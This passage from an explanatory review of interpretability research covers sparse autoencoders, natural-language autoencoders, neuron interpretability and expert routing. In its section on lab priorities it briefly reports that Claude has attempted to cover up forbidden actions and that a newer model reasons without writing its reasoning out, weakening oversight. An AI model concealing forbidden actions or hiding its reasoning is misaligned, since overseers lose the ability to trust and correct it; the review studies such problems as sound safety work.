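In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They had first hoped to train models whose neurons each had one meaning, but concluded that training favors neurons with several. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on for just one kind, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three the rest of the time, for an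 average penalty of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it turns on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens and the penalty is only ln 2, or 0.69, so the neuron gives better predictions when it has two unrelated meanings.

They therefore left the model as it was and trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its neurons' activations, with lists of 512 to 131,072 directions. They studied one list of 4,096 most closely. A typical latent was interpretable, and several had a specific effect on the output without matching any neuron. They avoided more powerful methods because these might find features in the activations that the model could not access. An autoencoder has much the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features.

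In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million latents. The best-known latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. The English name, the Japanese name and a photograph have no tokens in common, so this latent is hard to reconcile with the view that models represent only tokens.

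One convincing latent doesn't show that the whole list is accurate. A simple check is to replace the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and see how much worse its predictions become. The usual score is the share of the harm from setting the activations to zero that the rebuilt ones undo. The largest GPT-2 list in the study by Leask and colleagues scores 98%. The missing 2% means that the rebuilt activations leave out something the model uses, and it can still be a lot because setting activations to zero does enormous harm. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. In the replies, Leo Gao agreed that the usual score gives misleadingly large numbers, while Neel Nanda pointed out that converting the loss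 into computing power is difficult.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a longer list, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called *feature splitting*. It is not necessarily a problem, since a person can have both the concept "dog" and the concept "greyhound". But the penalty can also produce entries that the model does not use.

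If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, six latents would describe it correctly, with two active for a blue square. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each is present at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single latent for "blue square", pointing midway between them, can rebuild the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with room for nine latents can therefore lower its penalty by learning all nine combinations, even though the model contains only six features.

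The sparsity penalty also causes *absorption*. *A is for Absorption*, by Chanin and colleagues, describes a latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A separate latent for "short" carried the first-letter information instead. "Short" always begins with S, so including the letter in the word's latent lets the autoencoder activate one latent rather than two. A researcher who relied on the first latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent "short" as beginning with S.

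Some mistakes would remain even without a penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, as spiders and fear might, no method that only tries to rebuild the activations can reliably separate them.

### Longer lists and smaller parts

A longer list could be more complete, or it could just divide the same information more finely. To test this, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one autoencoder into another, a procedure they call *stitching*. If adding a latent from a longer list helped the shorter list reconstruct activations, the latent carried new information. If the reconstruction got worse, the shorter list already contained that information, and it was now being counted twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they mostly classified latents by how closely their directions matched. In GPT-2 Small,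 a latent counted as new if its cosine similarity to every latent in the shorter list was below 0.7.

In the list of 1,536 entries, 657 latents had no close match in the list of 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". The shorter list's average error was 2.70 when this latent was inactive and 3.29 when it was active. The longer list's error rose much less, from 2.23 to 2.52, so the shorter list had evidently missed something about the phrase. The researchers then turned the list of 768 step by step into one of 12,288 by adding new latents and exchanging groups of similar ones, and each kind of step improved the result on average.

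Short lists leave out some concepts, and long lists include entries that combine several. Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 list from about four entries, on average, of a new list of 2,304. The original entry for Albert Einstein broke down into new entries for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the entry for rugby included sport, Ireland and words starting with R. To check these breakdowns, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of an original entry's parts and asked it to pick that entry from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

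Leask and colleagues conclude that no length of list gives a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. Their evidence that the lists are incomplete is good, but their evidence that the units can be divided is a little weaker. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein that isn't a mixture of science, fame and German. Like the first autoencoder, the second was trained to use few entries, so its parts may not be the model's parts either. The study covered GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and its lists were all shorter than those for Claude. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether models have basic units at all, and suggest choosing a list length that suits the task.

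Engels and colleagues found the circle for the days of the week in the combined output of a cluster of GPT-2 latents, so someone reading the latents one at a time would not see it.

### Different runs and random networks

An inventory of a model's concepts shouldn't depend on the autoencoder's random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only those weights. For one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them between runs. They found similar disagreement in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders with the penalty described above shared more latents between runs than TopK autoencoders did, even at the same level of sparsity.

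The other 70% may still be meaningful. If a model has millions of features and the list has room for 131,000, two runs could each find real features and still mostly differ. Two runs could also divide the same region of activations in different but equally good ways. In either case the latents can still be useful, but one run's list can't be treated as the definitive list of the model's concepts. Paulo and Belrose likewise describe the result as a useful decomposition, not a list of the features that the model truly uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

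A harsher test is to run the method on a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. To score each latent automatically, they had a language model read some texts on which the latent was active and write an explanation, then measured how well the explanation predicted the latent's activity on other texts. In many cases, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones.

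Even in a transformer with random weights, the residual stream starts with the token's embedding, and traces of it survive through the layers. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent that is active on one particular token. A description such as "active on the word *short*" is easy to write and predicts that latent's activity very well, so a high average score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned. But there is no reason to expect a random network to give the English and Japanese names of the Golden Gate Bridge similar vectors, so this control doesn't account for latents that respond to both.

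### Latents that only track tokens

The random networks show why it matters how many latents just follow particular tokens. A latent for the token "short" shows only that the model received "short". Any count depends on what one classes as following a token. "Make sure" is a two-word phrase, and the Einstein latent is partly about spelling and partly about meaning, with an entry for words starting with a capital E alongside entries for science and fame. A more useful measure is the variety of inputs that activate a latent. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is active on several names and on pictures, whereas a token tracker is active on only one string.

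Ordinary autoencoders probably tend to learn latents that track tokens, because training treats each position as a separate sample. The token usually changes from one position to the next, so a latent for it greatly reduces the error. The subject of a passage might stay the same for hundreds of positions, but training doesn't reward the autoencoder for representing that consistency.

In 2025, Bhalla and colleagues introduced temporal sparse autoencoders, which add a term to the loss that encourages some of the latents to keep similar strengths at neighbouring positions. They report that this separates latents for meaning from latents for grammar without any labels. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) contains a preliminary note by Der, Kamath and Thompson on "turn-averaged" autoencoders, which analyse a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. These methods are useful for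 studying whether a model has categories for subjects, since a subject such as zoology belongs to a passage rather than a word. However, when training rewards latents for persisting, persistence alone doesn't show that a latent represents a subject. To show that one represents zoology, researchers still need to check that it is active in zoology texts with different vocabularies and that changing it affects what the model writes.

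### Knowledge without an entry

Better autoencoders might solve some of these problems, but Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that the aim of a complete list has a deeper flaw. In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), Smith identifies two assumptions behind this aim. They are the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis and the idea that each direction has a single meaning that a person could understand on its own. If both are true, a long enough list describes the whole model. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weaker version, that models represent *many* things as directions, but doubts the strong one.

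The second assumption is hard to apply even to "dog". "Dog" could be a simple concept or a collection of breeds, and it isn't obvious whether "greyhound" should be a separate entry or a variation of "dog". A long enough list could have one entry for every piece of data, which would be useless. Smith compares this to a character in a story by Borges who invents a separate name for every number, such as "Olimar" or "the Whale", and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system. A model may also use directions that mean nothing on their own, as a computer program uses a variable to count how many times it has repeated a step. The variable is essential to the program but doesn't describe anything in the input or output. A researcher who looked only at the texts on which such a direction was active would have trouble identifying it.

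Smith's objection to the first assumption comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished *explicit* from *tacit* representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it reliably behaves correctly without any such part. A chess program probably represents the board explicitly. It might also contain a statement of how knights move, but then it would need another mechanism to apply that statement. Eventually, some mechanism has to produce legal knight moves without consulting a stated rule, and the rule is tacit in that mechanism.

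The chess program AlphaZero is a larger example. Suppose it ranks one move above another because it searched 200 moves ahead and found better positions. The ranking must be explicit somewhere, since the program uses it to choose a move, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith uses this example to show that a system can have knowledge without having an entry for it, but doesn't expect language models to contain a literal search like this.

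If a sparse autoencoder finds no latent for a concept, the model may still have mastered the concept tacitly, so a gap in the list is weak evidence that the model lacks it. If tacit mastery doesn't count because a concept must be a distinct object, then a chess system that always moves its knights correctly might have no concept of how a knight moves, and a person who plays an instrument superbly without knowing any theory would lack many musical concepts.

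### Describing an activation in sentences

A sparse autoencoder's output is a set of numbered entries and strengths, which someone still has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with ordinary prose. Their method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

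‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the same error term as in a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the sparse code. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

Without preparation, the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as input. The researchers therefore first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, each paired with the activation at the end of the text it summarized. The reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations at this stage, and 60% to 80% after full training on three Claude models.

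The loss does not reward a description for being true, so the best evidence that descriptions are accurate comes from editing them. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two to the model's own activation at the line break. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

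A second experiment avoids the objection that the edit had simply made the word "mouse" more likely. Claude had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it almost always answered with an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were *penalised*, and converted the edit into a vector as before. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector. The edit didn't name a number that the model could repeat, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the rule.

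Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. The reconstructor therefore used mostly the meaning of the text, and the two models had not developed a private code.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and training did not reduce their rate. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring positions were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions agreed strongly with the latents of sparse autoencoders but were often more specific.

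A fluent description is weak evidence that an activation contains a concept, since a language model can write about concepts no matter which vector it receives. The edits are much better evidence that the activation contains a plan for a rhyme or a rule about rewards. But prose has no fixed units, so a description that mentions rabbits and rhyme doesn't show whether the activation holds them as two separate parts or as one. This method therefore produces a more readable account of each activation, but not a list of the model's concepts.

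### After the complete list

The laboratories that did most to develop this research have since changed their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Smith, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on making advanced AI go well. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

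Lindsey's reasons include recent problems with Anthropic's models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude has also attempted to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what it represented at the time. To answer a question like that, a researcher needs to find a few relevant concepts and show that they affected the model's behaviour, but doesn't need a complete list.

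Others still want to understand the whole network, but without using a second model. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly.

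## Whether single neurons or experts belong to a subject

The first test of distinctness is whether a concept has a part of the network to itself, and the evidence is mixed. The most obvious candidates for such parts are the neurons of the MLP layers. In late 2026, several groups reported that most neurons have one main function, contrary to what most researchers had believed for years. But a fact or a subject usually depends on many neurons.

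### What a gated neuron computes

In the simplest MLP, a neuron compares the incoming vector with one pattern. In most current models it compares the vector with two patterns and multiplies the results. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives the formula for such a *gated* MLP:

MLP(h) = W_down(σ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here h is the vector at a position, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Each neuron has three vectors of its own, one from each matrix: a gate vector g, an up vector u and an output vector w. Its activation is

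a = σ(g · h) × (u · h)

and it adds a × w to the residual stream. The function σ is usually SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into numbers close to zero. The gate is therefore open when g · h is large and positive, and nearly closed when it is large and negative:

| Gate reading (g · h) | Up reading (u · h) | Activation | Added to the residual stream |
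|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | 5.72 w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | −5.72 w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | almost nothing |

A gated neuron can thus be strongly active in two opposite ways, which researchers call its *poles*. The positive pole adds w and the negative pole adds −w, so the two can make quite different words more likely. They also respond to different inputs. When the gate is open, the activation is roughly the product of the two readings, and

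(g · h)(u · h) = ¼[((u + g) · h)² − ((u − g) · h)²]

so the positive pole responds to vectors that match u + g, and the negative pole to vectors opposite to u − g. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore treats the poles as separate units. A researcher who lumps them together may see a neuron with two unrelated jobs when each pole has only one.

### Why neurons looked uninterpretable

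In 2022, Anthropic wrote that it seemed rare for a neuron in a large language model to correspond to a clean feature. Cammarata recounts figures from two 2023 projects. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata took part in found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

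Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Superposition was the leading explanation, but it is only one possible cause. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two concepts, and the discussion under it includes the example of a neuron that tracks entropy. It would become more active when two separate pockets of different gases mix, and in other situations too. Someone who didn't know what entropy was would call the neuron polysemantic, though it represents a single quantity. Whether a neuron seems polysemantic therefore depends partly on which concepts the researcher has.

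### The reversal of late 2026

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that the early evidence was misread. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape that both share.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, kept the size and the training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for particular cars. If superposition had made the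 original neurons hard to interpret, the small versions should have combined unrelated things in one neuron.

This evidence comes from one image model. Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata thinks the offshoots appear as a neuron develops during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

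The 90% figure depends on where the auditor sets the threshold for a weak activation. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it counts as a Titanic neuron only if the threshold is high. A low threshold makes it something like a neuron for sea travel and the technology of the period. Cammarata makes this point and warns against relying on any single score. The auditor also has to decide what counts as related. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense, but a long enough chain of such steps could connect almost anything, so "one main job with offshoots" is a weaker property than belonging to one concept.

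*Media Monitor* lists several sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

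### Testing descriptions of neurons

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the neurons. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations on each pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to interpret.

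Next, they looked at what each neuron does in the network, not only at whether the texts that activate it seem similar. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases into *modes* with similar connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the great majority of their causal effect. However, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

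Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be undone.
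- Agents used the descriptions to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first of these tests is fairly easy to pass. The description "mentions of Colorado" would distinguish text about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responded equally well to Utah. The third is harder to pass with a vague description, but passing it shows only that the description captures one thing that activates the neuron, and other things may activate it too.

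The results also depend on the choice of texts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether they would hold for gibberish, under-trained tokens, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A neuron that seems to deal only with chess in ordinary text might also be active in some of these.

Other studies also find that strong activations are more specific to one concept than weak ones. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found neurons polysemantic over a broad range of activations, though their top activations could be as specific as those of the entries in a trained dictionary. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most closely associated with a concept respond to others, but that different concepts tend to activate a neuron to different degrees, with little overlap. A later layer could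 in principle use activation strength to tell the concepts apart. If models do this, a neuron can represent several concepts distinguishably, but it doesn't belong to any one of them.

### How many neurons a token needs

Even if every neuron had only one job, a model might use many neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, a limit taken from Tigges and colleagues.

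| Family | Sizes (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases. Tigges and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B keeps 7.8% of its active neurons under their rule, but they left out the *shared expert*, a group of neurons that is always in use. Including it raises the share to about 18%.

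These counts include the neurons that handle grammar, punctuation and everything else involved in predicting a token, so they don't measure how many neurons represent any one concept. But with this many neurons active, a list of them could be far too long for a person to read, even if each had a perfect description.

A narrow task can involve far fewer neurons, though still more than one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state. They also found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

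### The "John" neuron

Most descriptions of neurons start from the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. They read each output vector with the J-lens, which shows the words that a vector tends to make a model output now or later.

One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is active when the answer to a prompt is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or John, the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to combine computer security and the Bible if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output.

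It does so through its negative pole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gate reading is 3 and the up reading is −2. As in the table above, the neuron then adds −5.72 w. If the dot product of w with the unembedding vector for "John" is −0.5, the score for "John" rises by

−5.72 × −0.5 = 2.86

leaving aside anything that later layers do. The vector w itself would make "John" less likely. But in this neuron the gate opens only when the activation is negative, so what matters is −w. Someone who read w without checking the sign would get the wrong answer.

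Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is about individual cases, so a neuron could still contribute different things in different texts, for example through its two poles. Because the neuron's output vector is fixed, any other variation must come from the strength of the activation or from how later layers use the output.

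This example supports both sides of the dispute about tokens and concepts. The neuron has a single job, but the job is to promote a name. The program and the evangelist have nothing else in common here, so the neuron represents the word "John" rather than either thing the word refers to. A sceptic could fairly call it a token neuron. A neuron with a single job therefore doesn't have to represent a concept, and even if 90% of poles in an audit have one main job, we don't know how many of those jobs concern concepts. The experiment by Arora and colleagues provides better evidence for concepts in its intermediate step from a city to its state, because the model uses the state to find the capital and never has to write the state's name.

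### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see which ones a model needs to recall a fact. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still work out how the model recalls it, even though no neuron stores it alone.

In a hypothetical model that completes "The Louvre is in" with "Paris", one neuron might promote French cities, another famous museums and their locations, and a third capitals. Each would also contribute to thousands of other facts, and the model could still answer correctly if any one of them were removed. Each neuron here has a clear function, but none is dedicated to the fact about the Louvre.

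Whole subjects also seem to be spread across neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that should detect harmful text. These neurons usually did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If a single neuron fully represented harmfulness, a classifier would do little better than that neuron.

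They also examined public models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This doesn't prove that no part of the network is used only for cybersecurity, since the methods may have missed that part. But developers evidently can't assume that a subject can be removed as a unit.

### Whether superposition survives

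If most neurons have one main function, superposition among them is less necessary. Some overlap in the residual stream is still hard to avoid. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) add their output vectors to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so many of those vectors must overlap.

Linsefors makes a similar distinction in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026). She expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model that is using most of its capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposing both would cause too much interference. A model could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but she thinks this would probably use more capacity than superposing the neurons saved. She also cites a method for splitting a network's weights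 into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Others still consider neurons polysemantic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. They add that finding units with a single meaning wouldn't solve the whole problem. Two units that are never active together can still have a strong connection in the weights, because one writes to the residual stream, the other reads from it, and their directions happen to overlap. They call such connections *interference weights* if they are useless or harmful to the model. Someone who read only the weights might mistake one for part of the model's reasoning.

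Some neurons also seem to have several parts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) introduces ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weight vector into components that a person can read as groups of words. On 20 neurons from Gemma 2 2B, its descriptions scored 55% to 60% on a test of completeness, where chance was 20%. A simpler method, which took the neuron's top words in batches of 50, scored 4%. If these components are real, a neuron with one main function may still contain finer distinctions.

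*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compared neurons with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. Keeping only the strongest neurons changed the model's predictions less than using a transcoder did, although the transcoder copied the layer's output more accurately. Neurons were also at least as good for simple probes, but worse at detecting fine-grained concepts such as particular pairs of words. So neurons seem to be reasonable units for studying what a model does, though more fine-grained units exist.

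### How a router chooses experts

Some models have parts larger than single neurons that could belong to a subject. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called *experts*, and every token passes through only a few of them. Despite the name, engineers don't assign one expert to biology and another to law. Any division of labour between the experts comes from training.

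A small component called the *router* makes the choice. It multiplies the vector at a position by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score, and selects the highest. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the model uses two at a time. The first two experts process the vector, and in a common design a softmax over their scores sets their weights:

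e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 and e¹ / (e² + e¹) = 0.27

The layer then adds 0.73 times the first expert's output and 0.27 times the second's to the residual stream. The router chooses again at every position and in every such layer, so a passage about beetles doesn't go to one expert as a whole. Neighbouring words can go to different experts, and each word goes to a series of experts across the layers.

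### What experts specialise in

Early results gave little support to the idea that experts specialize by subject. Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. Its developers compared the experts it chose for different kinds of documents. The model used its experts in very similar proportions for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and technical papers from other fields. Only a set of mathematics problems differed, and only slightly. Syntax had a clearer effect. For example, "self" in Python code and the indentation of code each tended to go to the same experts.

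OpenMoE, a 2024 paper on another open model, reported that the model's routing depended mostly on the token's identity and little on context. The assignments formed early in training and hardly changed afterward. This routing is close to what the token-only view would predict, since "bat" would go to the same expert in a text about cricket as in one about caves.

The way engineers train the router may be part of the explanation. A router can come to favour a few experts and leave the rest idle, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. In *Demons in the Detail* (2025), Qiu, Huang and colleagues pointed out that training software often computed this penalty over only a few texts at a time. A router then had to spread even a single file of code across all the experts, which made it hard for any expert to specialise in code. When they computed the penalty over a much larger batch,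 a router could send most code to some experts and most prose to others and still use them all. Experts became considerably more specialised by subject, and the models also performed better. Some models may therefore lack subject experts more because of a choice by engineers than because of a limit on what networks can learn.

Later studies also found that context matters more than OpenMoE suggested. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compared pairs of sentences that used the same word in either the same sense or different senses. The experts overlapped more when the sense was the same. The token was identical either way, so the router must have responded to something the earlier layers had added to the vector. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that in the first and last layers, routing depended on the language, but in the middle layers,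 texts with the same meaning in different languages went to similar experts. Routing by token alone can't explain this, because the translations mostly have different tokens.

Routing also affects the evidence about clean neurons, because Tigges and colleagues measured neurons inside experts. A neuron can respond only to the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If an expert receives mostly Python code, its neurons will look specialised in Python even if they would respond to other things. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard method of grouping similar vectors, instead of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the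 result may not carry over.

### What a category for biology could be

No study described here has found a single neuron or expert that handles all of biology and nothing else. Cammarata's experiments with image models suggest that such a neuron would become less likely as models grow, if language models behave the same way. A small network may have one neuron for many kinds of animal, while a larger network, which represents more biology, may have separate neurons for beetles, wasps and spiders.

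A category for biology could instead consist of the neurons and experts that are active much more often in biology texts than elsewhere. Together they would perform most of the computation specific to biology. A neuron for spiders would also be active in horror stories, and one for enzymes in chemistry papers. Neurons and experts would therefore belong to biology to different degrees, and the boundary between biology and chemistry would depend on the threshold the researcher chose.

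Such a category would fail the first test of distinctness, but it would still be more than a label that researchers put on the texts, because they could use it to predict the effect of switching off the whole set. The model should get worse at questions about enzymes and spiders, including questions in French, while its answers about contract law and chess stay the same. If its answers about contract law got worse by just as much, the set would have been useful for language in general, and "biology" would be the wrong name for it.

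## Swapping one concept for another inside a running model

A concept passes the second test of distinctness if an experimenter can change it without changing other concepts. Translation is a convenient case because a model has to get both the meaning and the language of its answer right. Feucht and colleagues patched concept heads between translation prompts, which changed the word's meaning but not the output language. Anthropic researchers also traced multilingual circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in their 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, according to *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website.

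A newer method lets researchers name the concept they want to change. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, they could read the English words "big" and "bigger" from its activations. They replaced these with "long" and "longer" and left the rest of each activation unchanged. The model answered 长, the Chinese word for "long". If the edit had only made an English token more likely, the model should have written "long" in English.

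Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude in some sense thinks in English here. Neel Nanda, one of the outside researchers Anthropic invited to comment on the paper, is less sure in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He expects the English and Chinese tokens for the same word to have similar vectors that differ mainly in a component for the language. English tokens might also rank higher in such readings only because their vectors are a little longer. That would weaken the claim about English but not the evidence for a shared concept. If the two vectors have a common part for "big" and separate parts for the language, a model can change the concept or the language without changing the other.

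### The Jacobian lens

The edit relied on the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap also used to study the "John" neuron. The logit lens skips the remaining layers, and its readings are often nonsense except late in the network. The J-lens replaces the skipped layers with an estimate of their average effect.

A small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t alters the model's final vectors at that position and at later ones. The *Jacobian* is a table of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of a final vector for each unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

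J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this average table, rescale the result as the model normally would, and apply the unembedding matrix W_U:

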